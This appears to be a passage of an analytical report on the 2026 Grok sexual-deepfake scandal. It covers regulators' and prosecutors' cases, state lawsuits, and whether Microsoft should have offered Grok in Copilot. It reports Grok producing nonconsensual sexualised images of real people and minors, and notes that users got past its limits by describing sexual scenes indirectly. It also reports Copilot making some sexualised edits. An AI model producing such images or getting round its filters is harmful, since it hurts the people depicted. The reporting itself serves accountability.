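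In June 2026, WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official on Grok.com, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to bypassing the January limits were circulating openly. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that xAI removed the links WIRED had found.

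The June findings are strong evidence that xAI wasn't checking its website well, since reporters found the images before the company removed them. They are weaker evidence of what Grok would still generate in June, because some of the images could have been months old. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites an undated Reuters investigation in which Grok still sexualised pictures of people on request, even when the user said the subject hadn't consented.

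Nobody appears to have repeated the January counts, so there is no reliable figure for how many nonconsensual sexual images people make with Grok now. It is reasonable to conclude that the number on X fell a great deal and that the safeguards still had gaps months later.

In July xAI sued one of its users, whom it accused of generating child sexual abuse material. The company also sends tips about such material to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Harrison Dupré reports that, according to the center, xAI almost always leaves out key information, which makes more than 90 percent of its tips unusable. That weakens the company's argument that the answer is to pursue the people who misuse Grok, because investigators need those details to find these people.

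### Where the official cases stand

| Authority | Action | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok in January | Access restored |
| Ofcom (UK) | Investigation of X under the Online Safety Act | Open, no decision |
| European Commission | Investigation of X under the Digital Services Act | Open, no decision |
| France | Criminal investigation of X, xAI and Musk | With investigating judges |
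| California | Attorney general's investigation and a demand to stop | No reported outcome |
| Virginia and Oregon | Consumer protection lawsuits | Filed on 23 November |

Indonesia and Malaysia acted first, temporarily blocking Grok on the weekend of 10 and 11 January. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X promised further safeguards. The blocks quickly put pressure on the company, but neither involved a court finding about what Grok had done.

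In Britain, Ofcom opened its case on 12 January. According to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator is examining whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content and protected its users, including children. If Ofcom finds a breach, it must send X a provisional decision and consider the reply before making a final one. It can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue.

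In October Ofcom reported one finding against X, but it concerned pornography in general, which some users who hadn't verified their age could still see. After X changed its systems, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints, Digital Policy Alert reports. Ofcom also moved to the stage of deciding whether X met its duties. The sexual deepfakes remain part of the case.

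Even a decision against X could leave part of the problem unresolved. Ofcom has warned that current law limits what it can do about standalone chatbots, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Those limits are most likely to apply to Grok's own app and website, which the January restrictions did not cover.

European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said of the images on 5 January, "This is not spicy. This is illegal." The Commission opened a formal investigation later that month, which may be one reason Microsoft left European customers out of its Copilot preview. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle points out that X has published three annual risk reports, none of which assessed Grok. One report described the spread of child sexual abuse material as a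 "low risk item".

Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok in its risk reports because Grok was either part of X or closely tied to it. X could answer that Grok is a separate product from a separate company, but that is hard to defend when Grok replies to people inside X. The Commission will have to decide whether Grok is separate from X before it can say whether the reports broke the law.

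The European Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025 over its blue checkmarks, which regulators said were deceptive. The fine did not concern these images. X is challenging it in court with the US government's support, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). A separate EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in the first week of December 2026.

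France has the only criminal case here that names Musk personally. Prosecutors were already investigating X over its algorithms when they widened the investigation to include the deepfakes and suspected complicity in distributing child sexual abuse material. Police searched X's Paris office on 3 February, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Prosecutors summoned Musk for questioning on 20 April, but he didn't appear.

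On 7 May, Paris prosecutors passed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). French judges can take this step when they see serious or consistent evidence against a suspect. It is not a conviction, and the case may never reach trial. *Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026) reports that a senior Paris prosecutor, Johanna Brousse, was still calling for the step in a forthcoming book, so the judges seem not to have taken it by late August. In 2025, before the deepfakes became part of the case, Musk called the investigation politically motivated.

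California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation on 14 January and two days later sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop the creation and distribution of the images. The letter was not a court order.

### The lawsuits by Virginia and Oregon

On 23 November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon, both Democrats, filed separate but similar lawsuits. The defendants include SpaceX, X and SpaceXAI, which by then called itself SpaceXSI, for SpaceX Super Intelligence.

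Virginia alleges that the company removed standard safeguards to win users for a "lagging product" and marketed a "spicy mode" it had built to produce nudity. Jay Jones, Virginia's attorney general, wrote that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". The state also says X misled the public in January about its new limits, because people could still make the images on Grok's app and website.

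No court has tested these allegations. Rankin notes that both complaints rely heavily on press investigations, so they add little independent evidence that the events happened as reported. Their claims about motive would be new if the states can prove them. Internal messages about why xAI chose its safeguards could provide that proof, and the states may be able to obtain them as the cases proceed.

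The "spicy mode" allegation will probably be easier to prove for Grok Imagine than for the many images Grok posted on X. xAI advertised the mode, but Grok's account on X usually refused full nudity and produced pictures of people in revealing clothes instead. The states would need to show that the mode and the images on X resulted from the same decision to keep safeguards weak.

Both cases use consumer protection law, so the outcomes will depend largely on what the companies told the public. This may help the states avoid Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, which generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who specialises in online sex crimes, argues that Section 230 shouldn't protect X here, since Grok creates the image itself. A claim that a company lied about its own safeguards depends much less on that argument.

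Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation, the return of any "ill-gotten gains" and an order against further violations. Oregon is seeking similar remedies. The size of any penalty depends on what counts as a violation. Ten thousand violations would cost $25 million. If each of 1.8 million images counted as one, the total would be $4.5 billion, which a court is unlikely to accept.

SpaceXSI replied that sexual content involving minors and explicit images of real people made without their consent are "abhorrent" and have no place on X or in Grok. It said it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the image generator. In a longer statement, X said these people had broken its terms of service and worked aggressively to get around its safeguards.

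That may describe some of the users who made explicit images of children. It poorly describes early January, when people could get sexualised pictures of strangers through simple public requests, and an admission of lapses was posted from Grok's own account. The claim of prompt action is also doubtful, because X took more than a week after the launch to restrict the feature at all, and almost another week to stop it from putting real people in revealing clothing.

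### Lawsuits by victims

Three teenagers in Tennessee have also sued. According to their complaint, abusers used school yearbook and homecoming photographs to make illegal sexual images of one of them and shared them online. Vergnolle also cites an accusation, from press coverage in September 2026, that the company trained Grok on child sexual abuse material. No court has ruled on that accusation.

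In documents filed before it sold shares to the public, SpaceX told investors that it put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million, Clubic reported in June. Virginia and Oregon sued more than five months after that report.

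## Should Microsoft have adopted Grok after the image scandal?

Microsoft's choice of product is easier to defend than its choice of supplier. Microsoft has announced no image function for Grok in Copilot, so there is little reason to expect Grok to make sexual deepfakes in Word. But when the preview opened in September 2026, several authorities were still investigating Grok, and reporters had found sexual deepfakes on its website three months earlier. Few people seem to have asked Microsoft why it considered the company behind Grok a suitable partner, and Microsoft doesn't appear to have explained.

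### Who criticised Microsoft

Coverage of the announcement contains very little criticism of Microsoft. The clearest objection from a named writer came from Anderson, whose article for the technology site MSFT Unboxed had the phrase "the fit still feels off" in its headline. The article is weak evidence of anger over the images, because its summary is about Grok's irreverent tone on X. Windows Central reported the preview without mentioning the scandal. In November, buckleyPLANET raised the deepfake investigations, but as part of its advice to IT departments on choosing a model.

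Most of these writers cover Microsoft's products for a living, so their articles are unlikely to report protests. A campaign group, politician or shareholder may have objected elsewhere, but if so, the coverage did not regularly mention it.

Microsoft employees protested about AI in an anonymous open letter in November. *Joyless and demoralizing* (Kerr, 2026) quotes its complaint that "enforced adoption of AI tools is making our morale, work, and products worse". *Speed at all costs* (Vibes, 2026), a check of the letter's claims that Anthropic's Claude wrote, covers layoffs, compulsory AI use and trust in leadership. These concerns are about how Microsoft treats its staff, so the letter should not be counted as a protest against Grok. However, its complaint that workers get no say in AI strategy would presumably apply to the choice of suppliers too.

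Grok itself has had plenty of prominent critics:

- Thomas Regnier, the European Commission spokesperson, said in January that Grok's sexual images had "no place in Europe", according to Fortune.
- Jess Asato, a British Labour MP, asked the High Court in July to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok and stop it producing sexualised images of her. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, described the case as a test of an AI company's liability for its outputs.
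- Dan Rayfield, Oregon's attorney general, said in November that X and Grok had treated missing safety measures as "a feature, not a bug", as Harrison Dupré reports.
- The campaign group Privacy International wrote about the human cost of the images in *Collateral Damage*.

These objections concern what Grok did on X and on its developer's own services. To use them against Microsoft, a critic has to argue that a company shares some responsibility for its suppliers' conduct elsewhere. That position is reasonable, and people often take it about clothing factories or mines, but the critic still has to defend it.

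### Microsoft's answer and its earlier promises

Microsoft came closest to answering this question in its announcement. According to Windows Central, the company said its strategy gives customers "access to leading AI models while maintaining the trusted Copilot experience". It also described its general safety review. Neither statement explains how Microsoft weighed the image scandal or whether it asked SpaceXAI to change anything on X.

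Microsoft had already taken a public position on this kind of abuse. In July 2024 its president, Brad Smith, called on US lawmakers to ensure that laws against nonconsensual intimate images cover AI-made ones. That September, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Microsoft, Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere and OpenAI, but not xAI. The companies promised to test their models repeatedly during development to guard against "image-based sexual abuse", and to remove nude images from training data where appropriate.

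Read literally, those commitments don't stop Microsoft from offering Grok in Word, because they cover how a company develops its own models and Microsoft didn't develop Grok. The preview also has no announced way to produce sexual deepfakes. Critics can still fairly call Microsoft inconsistent for promising to help stop such images and then going into business with the company behind the most notorious case.

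Concerns about Microsoft helping to distribute Grok's image tools apply more to its online marketplace than to Copilot. The marketplace offers SpaceXAI's own PowerPoint add-in, which can generate images and came out within a week of the June reports about deepfakes on Grok's website. Microsoft doesn't run the add-in, and there seem to be no reports of anyone using it to undress people.

### Which objections depend on images in Copilot

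| Objection | Does it need Grok to make images in Copilot? | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Employees could make sexual images of colleagues | Yes | Microsoft has announced no image function for Grok |
| Microsoft is breaking its promises on deepfakes | Yes, on a literal reading | The promises cover a company's own models |
| Microsoft gives money and respectability to SpaceXAI | No | The sums are probably small, and administrators must opt in |
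| Microsoft weakens the pressure on SpaceXAI to reform | No | SpaceXAI may have reformed already |
| Customers take on legal and reputational risk | Only for images their own staff make | Customers have a contract with Microsoft and can leave Grok off |

Microsoft's controls are a strong reply to the first objection. They don't help much with the objections about money and pressure, which don't depend on what Grok does in Copilot.

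### Money and respectability

The price Microsoft pays SpaceXAI isn't public, but the total may be small for a business valued at $250 billion. Summarising a 30-page report with Grok 4.7 costs 4.6 cents at list price. If 100,000 people each made ten requests at that price every working day, SpaceXAI would receive about $12 million a year.

If 3 million people, about a tenth of the paid Copilot seats, used Grok that much, the figure would be roughly $350 million. So the objection about money is weak for a preview but would become serious after a general release, especially if Microsoft turned Grok on by default.

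Respectability matters more to SpaceXAI at this stage. Many people know Grok as the chatbot that praised Hitler and digitally undressed strangers. Copilot's menu lists it beside GPT and Claude as an ordinary tool for office work, and Microsoft's chief executive has publicly welcomed it. SpaceXAI's sales team can point to this when talking to other cautious customers, who may assume that Microsoft has already examined the risks.

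The usual reply is that administrators have to switch Grok on, which does protect organisations that want nothing to do with it. But SpaceXAI gained respectability on the day of the announcement, before any administrator had decided anything. The opt-in may not last either, because Microsoft soon changed the same setting for OpenAI from off to on.

### Pressure on SpaceXAI to reform

Outside pressure changed Grok in January 2026. PBS reported that Musk "finally began bowing to pressure" when X restricted the image generator after an international outcry. Indonesia and Malaysia lifted their blocks only after X promised more safeguards. A refusal from a large business partner would therefore plausibly have had some effect too.

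Refusing would probably have had a modest effect. Microsoft could withhold only a small amount of new business, while a country that blocks Grok takes away all its users there. Microsoft had also given up its clearest chance to refuse in February, when it added Grok to Copilot Studio only five weeks after X's second set of restrictions. By September it was extending a relationship that had continued through the scandal to a far more visible product.

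The public evidence from before the preview gives reason to doubt that SpaceXAI had reformed by then. In November the company said that its protections were "designed to refuse any request" for explicit images of minors or real people, according to Harrison Dupré, but that only describes what the safeguards are meant to do. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), which summarises WIRED's June investigation, reports that users got around the limits by describing sexual scenes indirectly. One of the deepfakes WIRED found showed Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children. She had sued xAI over similar images in January, so the company should have been especially alert to her case.

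In preliminary findings, Canada's privacy commissioner also saw no evidence so far that the new restrictions worked, and said that xAI may have broken federal privacy law by failing to build in proper safeguards from the start, InternetUA reports. SpaceXAI may have fixed the remaining problems over the summer, but it was up to the company to show that, and no independent test from those months seems to be public.

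Microsoft could have made such a test a condition of the deal, for example by requiring SpaceXAI to let an outside group try several thousand requests on Grok's app and website and publish how many Grok refused. Microsoft may have set conditions privately, but it hasn't announced any. It can still require a test, because it hasn't decided whether to offer Grok more widely, and a general release would be worth much more to SpaceXAI than the preview.

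This is the best argument against the way Microsoft handled the decision. It holds even if a boycott would have failed, as long as Microsoft had something SpaceXAI wanted and could have asked for evidence in return.

### Risk to customers

The legal risk from the image scandal looks small for an ordinary customer. A manufacturer that uses Grok to summarise sales reports has no obvious responsibility for pictures that strangers made on X. It still has to protect the data it sends to SpaceXAI, as it would with any supplier.

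The lawsuits probably won't cripple SpaceXAI. SpaceX had set aside $530 million for legal claims by May, according to InternetUA, which is only about 0.05 percent of the company's $1 trillion valuation in February. The figure predates the Virginia and Oregon lawsuits, so the final cost could be much higher, but the company could probably absorb it. If a court or regulator did force SpaceXAI to withdraw a model, Copilot users could go back to GPT or Claude.

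Reputational risk depends much more on the customer. A women's refuge, a school district or a charity for abuse victims would struggle to explain to the people it serves why it chose Grok when two other models were available, while a logistics company might never be asked. Some employees will object on principle wherever they work, and an employer could try to limit Grok to volunteers by using the group controls that Microsoft (2026) announced for outside model providers.

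For organisations in the first group, the sensible decision is to leave Grok off. Claude does better at office work in most published tests, so they would give up little.

### Other institutions that use Grok

The US government, like Microsoft, has accepted Grok despite a scandal. In July 2025, less than a week after the antisemitic posts, the Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In September 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for the government, agreed to a price of 42 cents for each federal agency that wanted Grok. On 12 January 2026, the day Ofcom opened its investigation of X, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that Grok would operate inside the Pentagon's networks.

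These examples show that Microsoft's choice was not unusual, but they do much less to justify it, because each buyer can point to the others without showing that Grok's developer fixed the problem. The US government also had political ties to Musk, so its choice is a doubtful guide to what a careful buyer would do.

The cases also differ in practice because the Pentagon chose a tool for its own staff, whereas Microsoft is offering Grok to other organisations under its own contract and brand. Those customers rely on Microsoft's judgement, which is a reason for Microsoft to explain itself more fully than the Pentagon.

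### What Copilot's human reviewers saw

Two weeks after the Grok announcement, Microsoft faced a separate story about sexual images from its own tools. *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (Cox, 2026) reported on 28 September that contractors were reviewing pictures people had uploaded to the Copilot chatbot for editing. It is based on internal documents, including instruction guides, real prompts and a message board for the contractors. Hundreds of people, at least, do this work.

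In a typical task, a contractor sees the user's request, the original picture and two of Copilot's edits, then chooses the better edit. In a harmless example from TechSpot's *Report finds that Microsoft Copilot's human reviewers can see users' uploaded photos* (2026), the user asks for a cup on a table, and the cup should be the only change. But contractors also had to judge requests to enlarge a woman's breasts, shorten her skirt or put people in sexual positions. One contractor told Cox that many prompts were "sexual in nature and dubiously consensual", with the faces uncensored. Another described a prompt that seemed intended to produce a suggestive picture of a group of young girls.

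The contractors' job was to grade quality. They were not there to decide whether Copilot should have refused.

The reports show that some people tried to use Copilot for the same purpose as the users who abused Grok, and that Copilot produced edits for at least some of those requests. They don't show how often this happened, so the number of edits can't be compared with the millions of images Grok posted. They also don't establish how many of the people pictured had consented, since some users may have uploaded photographs of themselves. Unlike Grok, Copilot didn't publish its edits as replies to the victims, but contractors saw them, which many users would not have expected.

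None of this involved Grok, and it reveals little about Copilot in Word, which business customers use under different data terms. But it weakens one defence of the partnership, that Microsoft's safeguards would keep Grok's worst output out of its products. The safeguards may well do that for text. However, they let through some image requests that should have been refused, so Microsoft would need much better evidence that they work before adding Grok's image generator to PowerPoint.

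The grading is also hard to reconcile with what Microsoft promised in 2024. It is unclear whether the contractors' ratings help train the image editor, but if they do, Microsoft could be rewarding it for making sexualised edits more convincingly. A Microsoft spokesperson said that the company uses customer data as its terms describe, including to improve products and "enforce our code of conduct", according to Bot Mutiny's *Microsoft Copilot Prompts Are Read by Human Contractors* (2026). That reply doesn't explain why contractors were comparing the quality of edits that Copilot could have refused to make.
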